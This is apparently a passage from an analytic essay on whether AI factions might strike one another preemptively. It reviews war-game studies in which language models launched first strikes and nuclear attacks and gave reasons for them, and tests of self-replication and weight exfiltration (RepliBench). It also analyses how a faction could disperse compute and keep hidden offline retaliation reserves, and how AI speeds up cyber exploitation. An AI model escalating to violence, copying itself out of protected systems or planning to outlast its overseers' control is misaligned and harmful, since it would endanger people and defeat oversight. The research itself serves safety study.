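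These people were quicker to attack than the players in Schelling's model, who hold off as long as the known danger is below a limit. One difference is that nobody told the volunteers how great the danger was. Each had to guess how likely a stranger was to attack, and what the stranger was guessing. AI factions would usually have to guess too. The experiments suggest that even if no faction were aggressive, some could still attack if they were as uncertain about one another as the volunteers were.

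Neither Simunovic and colleagues nor the 2017 study found that participants spared members of their own group, though both sorted people into groups on a trivial basis. Two AI systems with the same developer might have more in common than the members of those groups did, but a shared label alone may not reassure either system.

Fear does not always lead to a strike. In the first of three experiments in Song (2023), *Preemptive Strikes or not*, people facing a possible threat in a group setting felt intense fear and hope but did not change their behaviour. When Song made the groups more realistic, for example by adding punishment in one experiment and leadership in another, people tended to attack preemptively. So how a group of allied AI systems is organised might affect whether shared fear leads to an attack. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and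 Group Conflict*, cite earlier findings that belonging to a group arouses greed, while facing one arouses fear.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory game in which a rising power makes an offer in each of two stages, and a declining power accepts it or fights. The odds of winning shift towards the rising power between the stages. People fought less often when the shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit to later concessions, as the theory of Fearon and Powell predicts. Communication and repeated play also made war less likely. The experiment supports the theory better than the historical counts do, because the experimenters changed one condition at a time.

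### An attack-or-wait game for language models

Language models can play similar games thousands of times and give a reason for each move. In Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, copies of a model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended when one attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers. Attacking a passive opponent was best, then peace, then mutual attack, and being attacked while passive was worst.

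Chupilkin used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Each model played each of four versions of the game 20 times, for 320 games in all. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but Chupilkin told the models about this limit in only one version.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
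| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Two players who can send messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

Across the four versions of the game, 96.3 percent of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5 percent of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the basic game or in the version with messages, but when it knew how long the game would last, all of its games ended in war.

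A known ending matters because players can reason backward from it, which is called backward induction. In the tenth period an attacker has no future peace to lose, so both players should attack. Holding back in the ninth period then can't prevent an attack in the tenth, so both should attack in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Gemini's reasoning included these steps explicitly. The argument works only because each player prefers a one-sided attack to peace. If both preferred peace and trusted each other, they would have no reason to attack even in the last period.

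Adding a third player raises the risk of war partly because there is one more player who might attack. Each player was also more likely to attack in the three-player game, where 149 of 240 players (62 percent) did so, compared with 79 of 160 (49 percent) in the basic game. For both reasons, many AI factions could be more dangerous than two, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein found that additional rivals can also favour defence.

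Allowing messages seems to reduce wars between models, as it did between people in the preventive-war experiment. But the whole reduction came in the first period, before any model could read its opponent's messages, so the prospect of talking may have made the models more willing to wait. In the games that continued, one GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise if both had kept to the rule.

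The models sometimes gave preemption as a reason to attack. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Chupilkin classed 28 percent of the written reasons in the basic game as precautionary or preemptive, and 51 percent as attempts to cooperate in a game of unknown length. The 28 percent figure probably understates how common fear was among the attackers, because peaceful games lasted ten periods and produced many more written reasons than games that ended at once.

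The experiment cannot separate fear from greed, because a player who attacks avoids the worst outcome and may also get the best one. For these models, as for Fearon's gunslingers, an easy victory was better than peace. A more direct test would make peace the best outcome, as the preemptive-strike experiments with people do, and then vary how much a player loses by being struck. If the models still attacked, and did so more often as that loss grew, fear would be the likely reason.

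### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Simulated crises are more complex than these games and closer to diplomacy. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models acted for eight invented nations. Each turn, they chose from a fixed list of actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and could send one another private messages. The study compared five models, all now old. Most escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

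In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play 21 games totalling 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. When a side took nuclear action, an accident had a 5 to 15 percent chance of making it more severe, and only that side knew it was an accident.

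At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Claude crossed that threshold in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only one model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it.

That one deliberate choice came in the scenario closest to preemption. According to the instructions, the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and failing to act first meant certain destruction. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. Its stated reason was that GPT-5.2 had issued a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, perhaps to hide its last preparations.

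Claude reacted differently to the same instructions. It opened a game against Gemini by ordering its forces back to their positions from before the crisis, noting that its intelligence reports were only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". Gemini backed down in response, and Claude later escalated step by step and won. So the same model, given the same warning of an imminent attack, struck a threatening opponent and eased off against a patient one. A player driven by fear would behave this way, but two games are very little evidence.

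Claude also described the situation as a security dilemma. Familiarity with the theory gave it a reason for restraint but did not determine what it did. In a different scenario, it identified a dangerous spiral but still escalated sharply, reasoning that backing down would invite challenges from other rivals.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it won none of its open-ended games but six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of those eight, it was behind on the last turn and justified a nuclear strike by saying that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", which resembles the preventive motive. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that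 of the scenarios.

After nuclear-level actions, which ranged from open threats to actual strikes, opponents reduced their use of force only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Players that de-escalate only by reducing violence, and never offer terms, would miss many of the deals that are possible in bargaining models of war.

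Payne also had each model play one game against itself. Claude against Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished in seven turns, while GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted all 40 turns without a nuclear strike. Having an identical opponent therefore did not guarantee peace. The two games used different scenarios, so they do not show that the GPT-5.2 pair was inherently more peaceful.

### Prompts, menus and scoring

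Some of this aggression may come from the design of the games. In all of Payne's scenarios, the side that took the more forceful action in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A cautious leader might therefore have lost territory for reasons unrelated to fear. The models saw descriptions of the actions without their numerical values, but they could see the territory change from turn to turn.

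The models' reasoning also repeats wording from their prompts. Gemini justified its all-out attack by writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing", which nearly matches the wording of its instructions. Payne treats talk of closing windows in the power-transition games as support for theories of rising and declining powers, but the models were applying an idea that the prompts had already given them. In one of those games, Claude noted that the scenario explicitly described the opportunity as one that might not come again.

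In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured such effects on a much larger scale. They asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts, varying which real country had the leading role and which sentences were added. Each model answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

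The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23 percent for another Chinese model, GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

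These rates look far lower than Payne's, but Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts games in which a side used nuclear weapons at least once. If two players each had a 5 percent chance of using them on any turn, at least one of them would do so in 87 percent of twenty-turn games. Payne's players also faced an opponent who hit back, and they had a memory of earlier turns when making each decision.

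Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, although only the order of the options and the randomness in the model's output changed between runs. A single game is therefore weak evidence of what a model would usually do. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the options, varying the country and checking whether the options leave out a response the model would have preferred. They also cite earlier work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

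Unlike Schelling's players, who each have a fixed probability of attacking by mistake, a faction controlled by such a model would be more or less likely to do so depending on the language of its reports, the options its software offered and the way a warning was phrased. To estimate the danger, a rival would need to know both the model and these details.

### Playing a leader and defending oneself

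A model playing a president loses nothing when the president's country is destroyed. It may be choosing what would suit the character, or what leaders do in the histories and thrillers it learned from. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, so when Gemini called its unpredictability a strategic tool, it was partly repeating its prompt. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show what any of them would do outside a role.

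The reasons the models wrote have a similar weakness, since Chupilkin cautions that they are text produced under instructions and don't directly show how a model decides. Payne made each model write its assessment before choosing an action, and found that Claude's stated refusal to go beyond nuclear threats against cities matched its behaviour. But in open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. Payne suspects that training on human approval had made it reluctant to escalate, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

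Role-play can show that a model is able to follow the argument for preemption and act on it in a game. It can also show which conditions make preemption more likely, such as deadlines, additional rivals or warnings of an imminent attack. But researchers cannot use it to estimate how likely an AI faction would be to strike to protect its own compute or weights. Real stakes might make such a system more careful than a model that can destroy a fictional city without consequences, or they might give it a fear that no current model has had reason to act on.

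## Compute, weights and copies as targets

The danger a surprise attack poses to an AI faction depends on what the faction would lose and how soon it could replace it. Its weights may be safe if copies are stored on a dozen hard drives, but to run them it needs buildings full of specialised chips, electricity, cooling, spare parts, network links and someone to do repairs. A rival could attack any of these.

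### Data centres and what keeps them running

Very large data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports and social media posts, then works out their capacity from permits and commercial satellite images (*Methodology*). Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the biggest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A rival faction could buy the same satellite images. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that sites of this size give off too much heat to be put underground easily.

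Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An attacker with missiles would have to hit sites one at a time, but an attacker that broke into the software one owner uses to manage its machines might reach many sites at once. A faction that rented all its compute from one company could therefore lose several sites to a single break-in.

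The largest AI data centers have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's public database *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Even a faction that could afford to replace such a site would fall behind while it rebuilt. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a faction that lost the world's largest site and took 21 months to replace it with an equal one would have a site with one eighth the computing power of the new record-holder.

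An attacker could also shut down the chips by cutting their power or cooling. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a government might hire criminals in the rival's country to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections. Crews can usually splice a cable within days, but a wrecked substation takes longer to repair. Delaney also thinks that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage enough electronics to set a country's AI development back by years. An AI faction that used this method would also wreck its own compute if it had data centres in the same region.

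A faction that lost its chip supply could keep running, but it would find every other loss harder to repair. Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. The factories are few, conspicuous and concentrated in Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to end in war. If two AI factions bought chips from the same factories, an attack on those factories by either faction would hurt both.

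A site without network access can still compute, but it can't coordinate with the faction's other sites or hit back at a distant rival. Isolation also protects it from attacks over the network, so a faction might keep some of its compute offline.

Delaney's list of possible attacks on a national AI project includes assassinating its leading researchers. In an AI faction, copies of the model might do the research, and the faction could start new copies within minutes if it had spare chips. It would have more trouble replacing the people who maintain its machines, such as electricians, or the robots that did their work. Human workers could also leave, obey a court order or give in to threats.

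### Weights without compute

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. That fits on a wallet-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A faction could keep copies in dozens of places, and a rival could never be sure it had found them all.

A faction needs chips to run its weights. Suppose that one running copy occupies eight chips. A faction with 700,000 chips could run 87,500 copies at once. If an attack left it with one rack of 72 chips, it could run nine. Those nine would be as intelligent as before, but they would have to compete with tens of thousands of copies on the other side, so the faction could lose even though its weights survived.

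Delaney argues that China might steal the weights of the best American models and still fail to keep up, because it has less compute to run them on.

Stealing a model's weights leaves the owner's copy intact but lets a rival run the model, study its behaviour and search for inputs that make it fail. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of protection. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and many insiders, and level 5 a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI companies in 2025 as "remarkably lax". All five levels were designed for human attackers, so a faction facing a more capable AI might need stronger protection than level 5.

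Stealing model weights could make war less or more likely. Delaney notes that a country able to keep stealing its rival's latest weights may never fall far behind, and so may have no reason to launch a preventive attack. But if the thief found a flaw in its copy that would let it disable the original everywhere, it would have a large first-strike advantage until the owner fixed the flaw.

Attackers could also tamper with weights. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers who discover a sabotaged training run can go back to an earlier saved version, losing the work done since then. If the tampering planted a backdoor that nobody noticed, every later backup would also contain it.

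A faction that had lost its own data centres might try to run its weights on other people's machines. The UK AI Security Institute tested some of the skills this would take in *RepliBench* (2025), including getting money and compute, copying weights out of a protected system, and keeping a copy running. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best of five models had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries. That model struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute found that success on such tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent. It judged that a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed, but more capable models have appeared since.

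These tests measure whether a copy can find somewhere to run, but not whether it could gather enough chips to matter in a conflict. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is probably not in use by the leading AI companies, so a fugitive faction would have many chips to look for elsewhere. It would still need the owners of those chips not to notice its use of them, or to tolerate it.

### How many sites would survive an attack

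Suppose a faction has ten sites, and a surprise attack destroys each with probability 0.9. If the losses are independent, at least one site survives with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Now suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that all ten sites share a flaw that lets the attacker disable them together. The probability that at least one site survives falls to 0.5 × 0.65, or about 33 percent. Adding more sites cannot raise it above 50 percent unless the shared flaw becomes less likely. The table compares some ways to improve the odds of survival. It also gives the chance that at least three sites survive, in case one is too few to be useful. All the numbers are invented.

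| Sites | Chance of losing each site | Chance of a shared flaw | At least one survives | At least three survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | none | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 33% | 4% |
| 50 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 70% | 50% | 49% | 31% |
| 10 | 90% | 25% | 49% | 5% |

A faction that needs only one surviving site gains about as much from halving the chance of a shared flaw as from building forty more sites. If it needs three, halving that chance barely helps, and it has to build more sites or protect them better. Using different chips, software and suppliers at different sites would make a shared flaw less likely but raise running costs. The model itself is a shared flaw if one input can disable every copy.

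If each site independently has a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, a tenth of the compute survives on average, whether it is split among ten sites or fifty. Using more sites makes total destruction less likely, but the faction should still expect to come out of the attack much weaker than its rival. Splitting the compute would help more if the attacker had only enough weapons for a fixed number of sites, because each extra site would then reduce the share lost.

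### Could the survivors retaliate?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for when a first strike pays in a nuclear standoff. Let π be the probability that the strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of attacking. The attacker gains if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

Suppose the attacker's only possible loss is damage from retaliation, and the target needs one surviving site to retaliate. With ten independent sites, π, the probability that the attack prevents retaliation, is 0.35, so success would have to be worth about 1.9 times the damage from retaliation to justify an attack. The 50 percent chance of a shared flaw raises π to 0.67 and lowers that threshold to about half the damage. If, in addition to that flaw risk, the target needed three surviving sites to retaliate,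 π would be above 0.96, and success worth 4 percent of the damage would justify an attack. A faction with ten data centres can therefore have almost no deterrent even if it is quite likely to survive in some form.

The same paper argues that nothing like D exists in a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). It assumes the winner would dominate the loser in every field, so the loser could not retaliate. That is a strong assumption for countries with nuclear submarines, but it may fit AI factions better if data centres are all they have.

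However, retaliating might take much less compute than recovering. A small offline site could hold prepared attack software and enough copies of the model to use it. This reserve might do enough damage to outweigh the gains from a first strike, even though it could not win the war or rebuild the faction. Its software would have to keep working as the rival fixed its own security flaws, and the rival would have to know that the reserve existed without finding out where it was. Missile submarines meet both conditions, but nobody has shown that an AI faction could.

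In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, a reserve that could restore a faction but not attack would still make peace easier to keep, but only if it included chips to run the backed-up weights.

Some analysts recommend this kind of protection to the United States. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes the stable parts of the Cold War as its model and proposes making the whole AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the industry, and keeping enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to strike with impunity. The most discussed proposal about sabotaging AI projects, by contrast, advises governments to keep those projects vulnerable.

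### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a government with sole control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other country. If the government lost control of it, everybody would be in danger. Rival governments would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before either could happen.

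"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that if one government sought a monopoly on advanced AI, its rivals would start by secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that foresaw this would not try for a monopoly. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. It argues that governments are already close to this situation and could make it safer by agreeing on the order of responses, allowing inspections, and building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

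Delaney splits the prediction into three claims, for a case in which the United States leads China. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Given that, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months or more. Given both, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent, so someone could find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. The estimates are one analyst's guesses.

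Critics doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware varies more and has many operators, who could switch off the power before an attack spread. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

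Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI depends on hardware worth billions of dollars in a few enormous buildings. They and Mazarr seem to have different targets in mind. Destroying the three or four largest sites could interrupt a country's most ambitious training run while leaving most of its compute untouched. That would be a delay, as MIRI says, but it might give a rival enough time to catch up.

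### Seeing the danger in time

A government would also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less hardware than its American competitors. An observer might mistake chips bought for an ordinary cloud service for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a new algorithm because it wouldn't appear in satellite images. Spying to find out would also cause alarm, because the spy could be stealing the technology.

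Arnold fears that this uncertainty could start a spiral. If A expects B to attack once A seems close to superintelligence, A has a reason to attack B first, and B can work this out. This resembles Schelling's problem, except that the feared attack is a response to how fast A is growing.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence for it, not their proposal. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks governments would otherwise ignore a rival's progress. It is a less convincing defence of MAIM as policy, because preparing to sabotage rivals and announcing it could make governments react sooner to bad information.

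The dispute over red lines, the points at which a rival would attack, is similar. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest one at fully autonomous AI research, where large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that companies are moving towards this in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, and that there may be little time left once they have clearly crossed the line. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering compute in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. This would mean losing some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time.

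Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put months or years between autonomous research and superintelligence. They also say that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. But everybody would recognise a cyberattack on the grid as an attack, whereas companies also train better models to earn money.

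Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment of danger, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. If he is right, governments will have less reason to attack preventively and more time to respond to each change. He concedes that a government that believed otherwise might still attack.

### Vulnerable on purpose

Hendrycks and Khoja say that their critics compare MAIM too closely with nuclear deterrence. In their account, a government sabotages a project it sees as an imminent threat rather than waiting to retaliate against an attack. MAIM also does not require knowing who carried out the sabotage, since the expectation of sabotage can be enough to deter a project. They call this preemption, but most of it would be prevention, because the saboteur fears the rival's later strength.

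People disagree about protecting data centres because the nuclear argument for protection may not apply to AI. In nuclear strategy, a government that shelters its missiles has less reason to fire them early, which makes both sides safer. A government that shelters an AI project may instead be protecting a system that will soon give it power over everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid hardening that would look like a drastic escalation. Delaney lists staying below security level 5 among the options for people who favour MAIM, because it would let rivals see more and give them milder ways to interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to both secret sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

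Hardening reduces the fear of being struck now but can increase the fear of a rival's future strength. It also takes time, so a faction that sees its rival moving to protected sites might attack before the move is complete, even if both would be safer afterwards. Moving quickly, or at the same time as the rival, would leave less opportunity for such an attack.

### What carries over to AI factions

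Two AI factions would face most of the problems that Arnold and MIRI describe. Each would depend on compute that the other could find. Each would have trouble telling ordinary growth from a bid for dominance, and neither could easily say at what point the other had become too capable.

MAIM's gradual escalation would carry over less well to AI factions, because it relies on governments having much more to lose than their AI projects. If saboteurs destroyed every large data centre in the United States, the country would still have its people, its army and its nuclear weapons, so it could absorb the loss and negotiate. An AI faction that lost every data centre would have lost nearly everything, so even a limited attack on its compute could look like the start of an attempt to destroy it. Nuclear weapons also give governments a reason to keep sabotage limited, and AI factions might have no equivalent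 deterrent.

Other parts of the debate depend on human politics. Delaney argues that the United States would back down partly because its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Moving data centres away from cities lowers the stakes by sparing civilians, but an AI faction may not value civilian lives.

AI factions could still use a narrower version of the idea, in which each treats its rival's existing compute as off limits and threatens only new construction or training runs above a certain size. Sabotage would then slow the rival's growth without threatening its existence, so the rival would have less reason to respond with an all-out attack. But both sides would need to distinguish an attack on a half-built data centre from the start of a larger attack, and the weapons might be the same in either case.

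## Cyber attack and defence with today's AI

A faction that wanted to disable its rival's data centres without missiles would have to break into the software that runs them. Specialists have argued for decades about whether breaking into computers is easier than protecting them. Most lean towards thinking it is, but they often disagree because they measure different things.

### What the cyber balance could mean

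In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) finds that people use "offense-defense balance" to refer to the incentive to attack, the money each side spends, the damage done, the influence an attacker gains over its victim, or the inconvenience of security measures.

These measures can support opposite conclusions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faction spends $10 million a year on security while its rival launches 100 attacks at $10,000 each. One attack succeeds and does $2 million of damage before the faction restores its systems from backups. Attack looks cheap because the rival spent a tenth of what the faction did. But the faction stopped the other 99 attacks and could easily afford the damage.

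These figures don't settle whether attack has the advantage in Jervis's sense, which depends on how much more the defender would have to spend if its rival paid for another hundred attacks. They also don't show whether it is better to strike first, which depends on how much less effective the same attack would be after the other side had struck.

Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by a factor of a million. Damage is also an unclear guide to the balance between attackers and defenders, since cyberattacks have cost companies billions of dollars but played a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He doubts that a single balance is worth defining, and instead asks whether AI will shift each part of it toward attackers or defenders.

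### One flaw from discovery to repair

An error in a widely used program can let a stranger run commands on any machine where the program is installed. Somebody has to find the error before anyone can use it or fix it, and AI has made finding errors much faster. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, the company XBOW used AI to report more than 1,000 flaws within a few months in 2025. Attackers and defenders can both search published code on their own machines without alerting anyone.

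An attacker then needs an exploit, which is software that takes advantage of the flaw. AI also helps with this step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model found a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source database and built an exploit that ran code on the server. Defenders also want exploits, because a working one proves that a reported flaw is real.

When a friendly finder reports a flaw, the program's maintainers publish a patch, or corrected version. The patch and its accompanying notice also show attackers where to look, so everyone who has not yet installed the patch is in more danger than before. Schneier on Security mentions researchers who used AI to quickly reproduce hundreds of known flaws from public information.

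An AI system may need only minutes to write a patch, but somebody still has to check that it breaks nothing else. According to R&D World, Grant Bourzikas, the security chief of the internet company Cloudflare, has warned about teams that try to get from a vulnerability's disclosure to a working patch in two hours. He says they will introduce worse bugs than they fix if they allow less time than their tests need.

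Installing a patch is often the slowest step. Owners may have to restart machines, interrupt a service or wait for a manager's approval. They also have reason to be careful, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. When two flaws turned up in the programming language PHP in October 2026, the Canadian government shut down some of its websites while it installed the patches, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*.

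AI can therefore speed up both sides and still leave defenders worse off. Suppose attackers once needed ten days after disclosure to build an exploit and defenders needed fourteen to install the patch, which left machines exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the defenders' to ten, the machines are exposed for nine days.

Spreading an attack quickly does not require AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to between 3 million and 16 million computers. Lohn likewise expects AI to help little with steps that are already fast, such as scanning a network, and more with slow ones, such as finding flaws and writing exploits or patches.

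### Nine arguments for each side

Lohn collects nine arguments from earlier writing for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, and considers how AI might strengthen or weaken each. He does not try to decide which side is right.

| Why defenders may have the advantage | Why attackers may have the advantage |
|---|---|
| They design the network that an attacker has to cross. | They need only one success. |
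| They can limit the damage with backups and manual controls. | They choose whom to strike. |
| They can watch everything on their own machines. | They choose when to strike. |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford. | They choose what to do: steal, corrupt or shut down. |
| An attacker has to get past every layer of defence. | Targets are easy to find, because they offer services. |
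| There are more of them, and they share what they learn. | Defenders have to keep their systems running. |
| Attacks take time. | Defenders have more bureaucracy. |
| An attacker risks retaliation. | Defenders repeat the same weakness in many places. |
| Most attacks are illegitimate. | Many systems depend on a few shared components. |

For AI factions, the defender's control over its own network may matter most. The defender can disconnect machines, remove software it doesn't need and rewrite the rest. Lohn says that the best human attackers are thought to get into any target eventually, which suggests that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. That would change if defenders found and fixed nearly all the flaws in their software, or wrote more software that they could prove secure.

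Computing power favours the defender in some parts of a cyber attack. A defender can easily scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws. An intruder would risk discovery if it ran the same scan on the victim's machines or copied the data out for analysis, so it may have to use a smaller model. The defender loses this advantage when the software is public, because the attacker can study its own copy without that risk.

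Layered defence makes each attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying. If an attack has to pass five independent layers and each catches half of all attempts, only one attempt in 32 succeeds on average. An attacker who tries 100 times still has a 96 percent chance of getting in at least once. Each extra layer of the same quality halves an attempt's chance of success, so making ten times as many attempts offsets between three and four extra layers. But failed attempts can reveal the attacker's tools, and a defender who learns from them will be harder to beat next time.

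An attacker needs only one success, so a weaker system might beat a stronger one. In Lohn's example, a defending AI finds and fixes a million possible ways in, and an inferior attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker still succeeds if one of its thousand is not among the million. If the defender had fixed 99 percent of all usable flaws and the attacker's thousand were a random sample of them, about ten would still work. None would work if the defender had found and fixed every flaw the attacker could find. If two factions' models had learned from similar data, they might find many of the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

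Attackers also have an advantage because defenders need to keep their systems running. A failed repair can stop the defender's own work, while an attacker may lose little from a failed attack. Lohn thinks AI could help defenders considerably with this problem by predicting which updates are safe and working through long lists of overdue ones.

If one model writes most of an AI faction's software, it may introduce the same flaw at every site. Lohn suggests that defenders could tell AI programmers to vary their designs, which would be hard to arrange with human programmers.

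### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through without human help. In the range "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

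In December AISI published results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The models had to gain control of the research network. They started with a connection but no password, and AISI had not planted a way in.

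| Range | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never |
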